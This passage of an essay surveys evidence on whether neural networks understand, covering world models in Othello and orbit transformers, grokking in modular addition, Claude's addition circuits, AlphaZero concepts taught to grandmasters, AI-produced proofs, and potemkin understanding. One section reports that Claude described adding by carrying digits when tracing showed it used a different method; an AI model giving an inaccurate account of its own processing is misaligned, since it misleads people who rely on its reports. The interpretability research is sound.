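Planets have continuously varying states, made up of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. For the planetary tests, Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with an "oracle", a program that was given the true state. Across 100 invented tasks, the transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

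They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the transformer's answers. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five left out distance altogether. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's answers.

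These formulas show that the network's answers about force did not follow any single sensible law. The formulas are probably not laws the network contains, because symbolic regression will return some formula even for incoherent data.

Othello models also did poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Vafa and colleagues found that the trained models tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one model to reconstruct the board, it often got discs wrong, but the resulting board still allowed the correct set of legal moves.

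This is consistent with the editing experiments. Nanda and colleagues showed that Othello-GPT uses an internal board to choose its next move, the task it learned, while Vafa and colleagues showed that such models don't readily use the board for anything else. A person who understood the position could also say who has more discs along the edges. If understanding includes that flexibility, these models have at best a narrow form of it.

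### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit model failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had set it up. Their first objection was that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 narrow bins and given each bin its own token. These tokens start out as unrelated labels, so the network has to learn from examples that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. The original model learned this layout only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions off its token representations, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the model could hardly compute gravitational force, which depends on them.

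In tests on simpler data, using fewer bins greatly improved the map, but too few would make predictions imprecise. The network could also take the coordinates as plain numbers rather than tokens, but small errors then built up from one step to the next until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs.

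Even then, the network did not settle on Newton's forces. That depended on the context length, the number of past positions it could see. Newton's law needs only two, because the next position is approximately

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. With a context of two positions, linear probes could recover the force from the network's activations almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). With a context of 100 positions, this fell to about 0.9, but the probes could now recover the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The network's internal picture was closer to Newton's account of orbits in terms of force when the context was short, and to Kepler's geometric account when it was long.

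The Kepler-like network also predicted better over long stretches, because fitting a curve to many points makes it less sensitive to noise. So training for accuracy doesn't particularly favor the deeper law. An ellipse fitted to past positions, like Ptolemy's circles, can't answer what-if questions about the sun, but this doesn't lower a network's accuracy in training if the training includes no such questions.

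The exchange shows that near-perfect prediction does not reveal what kind of model a network has inside, and that the failure Vafa and colleagues reported was not a fixed limit of transformers. It is still unclear whether the Newton-like network would pass their test, because Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which do not show that the network would apply its information about force to a new task. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler simulation in which every planet orbited the same fixed sun, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. And they chose a context of two because they already knew the form of Newton's law, which someone looking for an unknown law would not know.

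Large general models read numbers as tokens and have very long contexts, the two conditions that made networks in the orbit experiments less likely to learn Newton's law. But their training text includes physics books that state the law and many problems that apply it, so they do not have to discover it from positions alone. Gurnee and Tegmark, cited by Beckmann and Queloz, found directions for latitude and longitude in Llama-2, which is some evidence that general models contain a kind of map. However, a map of fixed places is much simpler than a law of motion, and so is an Othello board, which has only 64 squares and nothing hidden. To show that a general model uses Newton's law as an internal model, researchers would have to find where it represents force, edit that representation, and check that its answers about planets, tides and falling objects all change to match.

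## How does their processing differ from human thinking?

Researchers can find an internal board or map in a network without knowing how the network gets from a question to an answer. For most tasks, the steps are still unknown. Addition is an exception, because researchers have traced it in detail in both a tiny network that does nothing else and a commercial chatbot.

### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where 55 + 71 is 13 (126 − 113). Its inputs were pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, and each number was a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 56 comes after 55.

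The researchers worked out the network's method from its weights and activations. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On the simplest circle, a full turn stands for 113, so 55 is about 175° and 71 is about 226°. They add up to about 401°, a full turn plus 41°, and 41° is the angle for 13. The network doesn't need to subtract 113, because an angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero.

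To combine two angles x and y, the network stores their sines and cosines and uses a formula from school trigonometry,

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

along with a similar one for the sine. It then gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113).

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and each k corresponds to a separate circle, where the numbers go around k times as fast. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, and the right answer makes this happen on every circle.

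A single slow circle would be a poor guide, because the cosine curve is almost flat at the top. With k = 1, the right answer 13 scores 1 and the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998. Faster circles separate neighbouring numbers better, but they also give high scores to some wrong answers further away. The network solves this by adding up five circles. For 55 + 71, if all five count equally (the trained network gives some more weight than others), the scores are:

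| Circle | c = 13 | c = 14 | c = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| k = 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| k = 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| k = 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| k = 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The number 21 scores almost as high as 13 on the first circle but nearly as low as possible on the second, and only 13 scores high on all five circles.

To test this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's output. Its predictions got clearly worse when they deleted any one of the five frequencies, but deleting everything except those five reduced its error by 70%.

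### From memorising to generalising

The network did not use this method at first. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it soon got all of those right while failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, its accuracy on pairs it had never seen jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking, after Robert Heinlein's word for an alien form of deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation.

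Nanda and colleagues found that a gradual change in the network produced the jump, even though it looks like a flash of insight. They tracked how much the network depended on its five frequencies at each stage of training. For the first 1,400 passes, it only memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, it built the circuit for adding angles, but it still performed poorly on new pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only when it then lost the memorised answers.

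The networks switched from a memorised table to a compact circuit because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. The circuit needs smaller weights than the table, so once both existed, the penalty favoured the circuit. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never switched.

In effect, the network began as LOOK-UP and became something like EQUATION. Beckmann and Queloz count this as principled understanding, the highest of their three tiers. They call this understanding "crystallized" because, after training, the network can apply its principle to new sums but can't work out a new principle for a new kind of problem.

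The method is unusual, but people can understand it. Counting hours on a clock face is adding by rotation, though nobody adds by summing five cosine waves. It is also only one possible solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later work in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same task.

Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed stranger at first, because researchers looking for a few key frequencies found a jumble of all of them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the jumble to the researchers' mathematical tool, which suits addition. With a tool suited to multiplication, the pattern became simple. The network turns multiplication into addition by replacing each number with an exponent. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Engineers used the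 same idea when they multiplied with logarithm tables and slide rules. Some of the apparent strangeness came from the researchers' method of analysis, as it did with the "mine" and "yours" discs in Othello-GPT.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

A language model has to learn arithmetic along with everything else. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable stand-in for the model, replacing its neurons with 30 million features, and traced how those features influenced one another. They checked the results by changing features in the real model.

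Researchers found that an AI model adds 36 and 59 using two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activating a feature for a sum ending in 5. Neither path gives the answer by itself, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

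Like most people, Claude has memorised that 6 and 9 make 15, or at least a number ending in 5. People also estimate sums, often as a check. Claude's method differs from the school method mainly in that it doesn't carry the 1. It works out the sum's approximate size and last digit at the same time, and uses the estimate in place of the carried digit.

Claude also uses these parts outside arithmetic exercises. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. This is more flexible than anything Vafa and colleagues found in their orbit and Othello models. But citations are common in training text, so the result does not show that Claude could use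 the feature in a completely unfamiliar task.

The researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, and it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the calculation in that same conversation, they found the same two paths as before. They explain that Claude learned to describe addition from people's written descriptions, but learned to do it through a separate process of weight adjustment. A model can therefore describe a human method when it used a different one, though this doesn't settle whether models can ever report their own processes.

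Addition is an unusually clear case. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the stand-in model reproduces the real one imperfectly. But other work also supports the finding about addition. Beckmann and Queloz cite several other studies in which language models combined rough estimates with remainders. Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, so the chatbot and the tiny network both do modular addition.

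### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz think the two paths are typical of how language models work. A large network has room for an enormous number of mechanisms, and little in its training forces it to settle on one per task, so it ends up with many working in parallel, from rote memory to real principles. Beckmann and Queloz compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

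Models combine several methods on other tasks too. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first identifies Texas and then its capital, but it also uses a shortcut in parallel. In simple medical cases, Lindsey and colleagues found many rules of thumb running in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. Othello-GPT has an internal representation of the board, but it also has neurons that track how far play has progressed and favour edge squares late in the game.

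Beckmann and Queloz's more systematic evidence comes from the 2025 paper *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, by Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues. Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are, and curvature here means how sharply the average loss rises when a particular part of the weights changes. The average rises sharply if many kinds of text depend on that part, but hardly at all if only a few passages do, because the damage to those passages is averaged over all the text.

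The researchers removed low-curvature parts from three layers of an open language model, OLMo-2 7B, and measured how much of its original performance remained.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mainly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

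The damage could be very specific. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and gave the total as 220 instead of 260. It also lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. Its accuracy on who runs a company fell by 78%, while its accuracy on a country's largest city hardly changed.

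This is good evidence that a single model contains both widely shared mechanisms and parts with narrow uses, but weaker evidence that the narrow parts are of low quality. An excellent circuit that only does sums would also have low curvature, because most text contains no sums. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the parts they removed might contain precise and sophisticated structure. So the fact that arithmetic is close to recitation in the table doesn't prove that the model had memorised its sums.

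### When content interferes with logic

Beckmann and Queloz also argue that worse mechanisms can override a good one in the same model. Their evidence involves syllogisms, arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are C." A syllogism's validity depends only on its form, so it shouldn't matter what A, B and C stand for.

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, syllogisms with the last word missing. They found a circuit that completes them in an odd way:

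1. Early parts of the network favour the wrong answer, B, because the text has already said "All A are B".
2. Other parts detect that B occurs twice.
3. A later part suppresses B.
4. Others carry C to the end of the sentence, where it becomes the most likely next word.

GPT-2 starts towards a wrong answer and then corrects it, whereas a trained logician would apply a rule. Even so, the circuit is fairly general. It still worked when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers or wrote "each" instead of "all". When they disabled the other attention heads, the parts that move information between words, the circuit was enough to restore the model's full performance on abstract syllogisms.

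The results with real words were mixed. Removing the circuit always hurt performance, so GPT-2 was still using it. The circuit was largely sufficient when the premises were true, but not when they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Kim and colleagues also changed the first term ("pilots" here), which shouldn't affect whether the last word is "blond". The change had almost no effect on average in abstract syllogisms, but it often had a large effect with real words. They concluded that GPT-2's knowledge of the world was interfering with its logic.

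Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tested how well newer models judge whether arguments are valid. One argument was valid but sounded absurd: "All apples are vegetations" and "All vegetations are institutions", so some apples are institutions. On their measure of how much plausibility affected the answers, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters scored 44, while Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion scored only 5. Steering the models' activations reduced these scores to about 6 and 1. Steering didn't help every model, but a model it did help could evidently judge less by plausibility and more by form.

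These results support the claim that mechanisms of different quality compete inside a model. They don't show that such competition is inevitable, since the models were all small and plausibility had little effect on the best of them. People make the same kind of mistake, and psychologists have long known that they tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) makes the comparison in its title, and *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the effect as well documented in people. The second paper tries to reduce the effect by moving a model's activations for sentences like "All flowers need water" towards those for "All X need Y".

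### Trust, and what difference remains

Beckmann and Queloz think this mixture makes models less trustworthy even when they do understand something. If a person can answer a wide range of questions about engines, she probably understands them, because few people could memorise so many separate answers. A model can memorise far more, so the same success is weaker evidence of understanding. Finding a good circuit inside the model gives limited assurance, since other mechanisms may outweigh it on the next question, as happened with GPT-2 and the false premises.

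Like language models, people rely heavily on mental shortcuts, as psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman have shown, and their minds run competing processes in parallel. Beckmann and Queloz accept this similarity but argue that people can also override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They regard this drive for simplicity as the basis for trusting someone's understanding, and they say language models lack it.

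That contrast is probably too sharp. Weight decay made the modular addition network replace thousands of memorised answers with one circuit, which is a kind of simplicity even if the network wasn't seeking it. That network had only one task, though, and large language models clearly retain a lot of memorised text. Overriding shortcuts is also a matter of degree. People often fail to do it, as their mistakes with syllogisms show, while GPT-2's circuit corrects an error from elsewhere in the network. Beckmann and Queloz themselves describe models as having scattered, isolated checks. More capable models than GPT-2 or Claude 3.5 Haiku may have better ones.

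Researchers can trace how Claude adds numbers feature by feature, but nobody can do the same for a person's brain. Researchers therefore compare Claude's processing with the method people learn at school and can describe. Underneath that method, the brain may also combine rough estimates with memorised facts. The evidence shows that Claude's processing differs from the procedure people consciously follow, but it is much weaker evidence of how Claude's processing differs from what their neurons do.

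Still, a person can choose to follow the school procedure, keep track of the carried digit and check the columns. Claude did nothing like that when it produced 95 in one step. It can come closer by writing out its working, because each digit it writes, including the carried 1, becomes part of the text it uses for the next step, even if it still finds each digit by its own methods.

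## Can a model have concepts that people lack?

Claude adds 36 and 59 by an unfamiliar method, but the properties it tracks, the rough size of the sum and its last digit, are familiar. A system with non-human concepts would draw distinctions that people do not draw. Perhaps nobody has taught people to draw them. A Roman engineer had no concept of a logarithm, but a good teacher could have explained it. Perhaps the concepts are hard to learn, as those of quantum field theory are without years of preparation. Or perhaps no human brain could acquire them, however good the teaching. Nearly all the evidence concerns the first two possibilities, although the word "alien" suggests the third.

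### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The most direct evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts missing from human play. They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

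AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In each position the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. The researchers assumed that a concept lies behind this choice, such as making one's pieces more active, and that the concept is a direction in the network's activations. They looked for a vector **v**, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfied

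**v** · **z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**ₜ⁻ at every step t,

where **z**ₜ⁺ stands for the activations t moves into the chosen line and **z**ₜ⁻ for those t moves into a rejected one. In other words, the concept had to be at least as strongly present throughout the good line as in the worse one. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, because the concepts behind such disagreements probably developed late in training.

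Many of the resulting vectors were useless or stood for familiar ideas, so the researchers filtered them in two stages:

1. **Teachability.** They found positions that exemplified a concept, and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students that studied a concept's positions improved more than students that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors.
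2. **Novelty.** They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and worked out the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions could rebuild it more accurately than the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

About 17 of every 1,000 vectors remained after filtering. "Novel" has a limited meaning here because the test compares AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games as AlphaZero's own network represents them. A concept could pass even if grandmasters had thought of it but seldom played it.

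One of the surviving concepts explains an odd bishop move by AlphaZero, playing White. AlphaZero moves the bishop too far, Black drives it away with a pawn, and it retreats to a good central square, where the natural move would have put it at once. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position. White can later give up the queen, which chess players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and still gain the advantage. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

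Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. According to Schut and colleagues, the combination surprised the grandmaster who studied it, and he called one of the ideas useful but "not natural". They also admit that it isn't obvious what the concept's example positions have in common. They can identify the concept by a vector and examples, but they can't fully define it in words.

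Each grandmaster received three or four concepts that no other player received. The grandmasters tried about four puzzles for each concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then tried new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
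| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because their own counts imply one of at least 0.32. They describe the study as only a proof of concept.

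The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The researchers compared concept lessons with lessons from random AlphaZero positions when the students were networks, but they describe no such comparison for the grandmasters. The grandmasters' improvement could therefore come from practice, from easier puzzles in the second round, or from a general lesson such as "look for slow, strange moves". Schut and colleagues accept that such a general lesson may explain part of the gain, though they think it affects top players less because they routinely look for unobvious ideas.

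The results are consistent with AlphaZero having useful ideas that nobody had yet taught, some of them hard to learn. Even after seeing a solution, one grandmaster called it a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". Nobody improved on five of the concepts, but only one player studied each of these, for a limited time, so this is not evidence that they are unlearnable.

### Strange proofs or only new ones?

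Mathematics became a much larger source of evidence in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Proofs like these are a natural place to look for any mathematical concepts that models have and people lack.

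A computer can sometimes refute a general claim without any new concept, by searching until it finds an exception. But djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report a similar share, 78 of 372, among the results OpenAI released on 6 October. They also estimate that the computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, which makes brute force an unlikely explanation.

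Many mathematicians were astonished by which problems had been solved, but they didn't necessarily find the ideas foreign. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a manifold (a kind of space that can have any number of dimensions) with a related object from another branch of mathematics. OpenAI's solutions used the trick on two problems that "could not be farther apart". Sauer found the solutions "deeply creative", but they drew on a concept he already had.

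People have also quickly learned some of the AI systems' ideas. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, researchers adapted the counterexample's core technique within a week and disproved another major conjecture.

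Something similar happened in computer science in October, when an internal Anthropic model produced a proof that refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. One problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the other is to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The improvements are tiny. For the list problem, the number of steps falls from around n² to around n^1.9992, where n is the length of the list. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), which would be hard to do without understanding its ideas.

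OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication was surprising because the answer was an unexpected number, not because it involved a concept that people lack. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4, so about n^2.25 steps are both enough and necessary. Andreas Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that outside researchers have since re-proved the part that gives the faster method. The researchers who expected 2 had guessed wrong, but anyone who understood the question can understand the answer.

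Other mathematicians had more trouble with the proofs. A Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Either strange ideas or bad writing can make a text unintelligible. Henry Wilton, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had only glanced at the papers but thought the write-ups "vary wildly in quality", and expected checking and digesting them to take months.

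The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he has no doubt mathematicians could do "all sorts of new things" with the clever ideas in all 372 papers, if and when they understood them.

These accounts suggest that the proofs are new and sometimes hard to learn, but still a familiar kind of mathematics. The accounts provide less information about the models that found the proofs. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of OpenAI's results came with the prompts or any summary of the model's attempts. A model could use distinctions that nobody has named to decide which approaches are promising, then write up the result in ordinary mathematical terms.

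### Do networks and people arrive at the same concepts?

We have some reason to expect humans and machines to share many concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) detected many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations, although it had never seen a human game and was not rewarded for playing like a human. People and AlphaZero probably both developed these concepts because they help to win games.

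Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a much more general version of this idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, suggesting that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared representation of the world. They tested this by comparing which things different networks represent as similar. For example, if an image network represents two photographs as similar, a language model might also represent their captions as similar. They found that better language models matched image networks more closely on this measure.

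Later tests gave mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one text model's vectors into another's without any matching pairs of examples, which would be very hard if the two models arranged texts in unrelated ways. But in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common similarity measures rise simply because networks get larger. After they corrected for this, most of the overall convergence disappeared, though different networks still tended to place the same items close together.

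These studies mostly compare networks with one another, not with people. The networks also learn from text and photographs that people produced, so their agreement may partly reflect this shared material. AlphaZero is better evidence of independent convergence because it trained without human games.

Recent studies of single neurons, the units that make up a network, also suggest that models use familiar concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, if one treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. The standard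 view had been that a neuron usually mixes several unrelated concepts, which is one reason researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features.

This makes it less likely that the inside of a language model is a jumble people could never make sense of, but it doesn't rule out unfamiliar concepts. People judge whether a neuron is understandable partly by whether they can name what it does. A familiar name may fit only the neuron's strongest activations, as with Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Neurons without one clear function might do several things, do nothing useful, or track something nobody has a word for. A concept can also be spread across many neurons.

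In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in deeper layers, where they describe the representations as "alien". The drop in accuracy doesn't establish that. The concepts may still be present in a form the researchers didn't test for, since Othello-GPT's representation of the board also looked tangled until researchers tried the labels "mine" and "yours". The network may also have already used the concepts by the deeper layers, where it could be selecting a move.

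Image recognition is a clearer case of networks using something people cannot perceive. By the late 2010s, researchers knew that a tiny change to a photograph of a dog, invisible to people, could make a network classify it as a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues suspected that such changes exploit patterns that really occur in pictures of cats.

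To test this, they altered photographs so that a trained network classified each one as a randomly chosen class, and then labelled the photographs with those classes. To a person, the collection looked full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled as cats. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs. It got about 63% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The visible content of the training pictures didn't help predict their labels, so the new network must have learned from the invisible patterns.

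Different networks tend to learn the same patterns, which helps explain why a change to an input that fools one network often fools another. Networks can therefore share features that people don't use, so this overlap is not enough to show that their concepts are human.

It is less clear that these patterns are concepts people lack. People probably cannot learn to see the patterns in photographs, but that is a limit on perception, and they might still come to understand the patterns by other means. People cannot hear most bat calls, for example, but biologists record the calls with instruments and understand them.

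### Could anyone recognise an unlearnable concept?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a wholly alien set of concepts makes no sense. He reasoned that if two groups have different sets of concepts, at least part of one group's language must be impossible to translate into the other's. But if nobody could translate any of the noises that some creatures made, we would have no good reason to think the creatures had a language. To count the noises as speech, we would have to credit the creatures with detailed beliefs and intentions, and we could not work those out without interpreting what they say.

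Davidson argued that we cannot make sense of a sentence being true but untranslatable, because we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation. For example, to explain what makes the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" true, we say that it is true if and only if snow is white, which uses a translation of the sentence.

Davidson thought that even partial differences in concepts were hard to identify. Suppose a friend sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar kind of sailing boat. He may have misjudged the position of the boat's mast, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. We can interpret him only if we assume that he agrees with us about most things, and there may be no sharp line between a different belief and a different concept.

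The argument against total untranslatability is not very relevant to language models, because they use human languages and people can usually interpret what they write. It is even less relevant to formal mathematics. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Such a proof defines any new concept using terms that already exist in Lean, so it can be translated. But it could be so long or badly organised that no person would ever see why it works.

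In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel objected to Davidson's conclusion. Some people lack the mental capacity to ever understand general relativity. If everyone were like that, a philosopher among them might use Davidson's argument to conclude, wrongly, that no concepts were beyond their reach. More capable beings might likewise have concepts that we can't understand.

Nagel's objection is a convincing argument that concepts people lack could exist, but it doesn't give us a way to find them. One possible way, in chess, is to measure whether a concept helps another network choose better moves, which anyone can do without being able to say what the concept is. Schut and colleagues selected AlphaZero's concepts partly by this test. Davidson would probably not have called these vectors concepts, since he thought that a creature needs language to have thoughts, but Schut and colleagues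 define a concept only as a unit of knowledge useful for some task.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) are more open than Davidson to alien content, meaning thoughts or statements about things that people cannot think about. They say that minds could have different contents from ours, or even radically different kinds of mental states, and that human benchmarks would be the wrong way to look for such minds. They imagine aliens with perfect recall who conclude that humans have no minds because humans can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago.

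But Cappelen and Dever accept that anyone who thinks alien minds are possible must explain what evidence there could be for them, and they call their own chapter on alien content "speculative". They also deny that research on networks' inner workings can reveal a language model's mental states. If they are right, even the case Pierucci and colleagues describe, in which researchers can measure and alter a distinction but not state it, would not establish alien content.

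To show that people cannot learn a concept, researchers would need to show that it improves a system's performance, that other networks can learn it, and that human experts still cannot learn it after long practice with good explanations. One failed lesson would not be enough. The grandmasters had limited time and saw only AlphaZero's preferred lines. They could not try their own moves against it to find out why it had not chosen them, and Schut and colleagues suggest allowing this as a next step. Even repeated failure might only mean that nobody had found the right way to teach the concept. Many teenagers now learn calculus at school, though only a few mathematicians could follow it in the seventeenth century.

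## What do failures that no person would make show?

A mistake that no person would make is easier to recognise than a concept that people lack. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When the researchers asked it to write in that scheme, it chose words that did not rhyme, then correctly judged that they did not. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

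### Why exams work for people

An exam covers only a tiny part of what an examiner could ask. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, exams still work because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake.

To state this exactly, let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each text in X the value 1 (valid) or 0 (not valid). One interpretation, f*, is correct. Let H be the set of all interpretations that people might have, right or wrong. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts from X, with no unnecessary members, such that for every f in H,

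if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers every keystone question correctly must understand the concept, because no human misunderstanding would produce all those right answers. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers them all correctly but still misunderstands the concept.

Exams designed for people are safe to use on models if models misunderstand things only in the ways people do. Otherwise, a model could have a misunderstanding that the exam wasn't designed to catch. For example, a driving examiner doesn't check whether a candidate can tell a shadow from a hole in the road, because every human candidate can.

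### Defining a concept and using it

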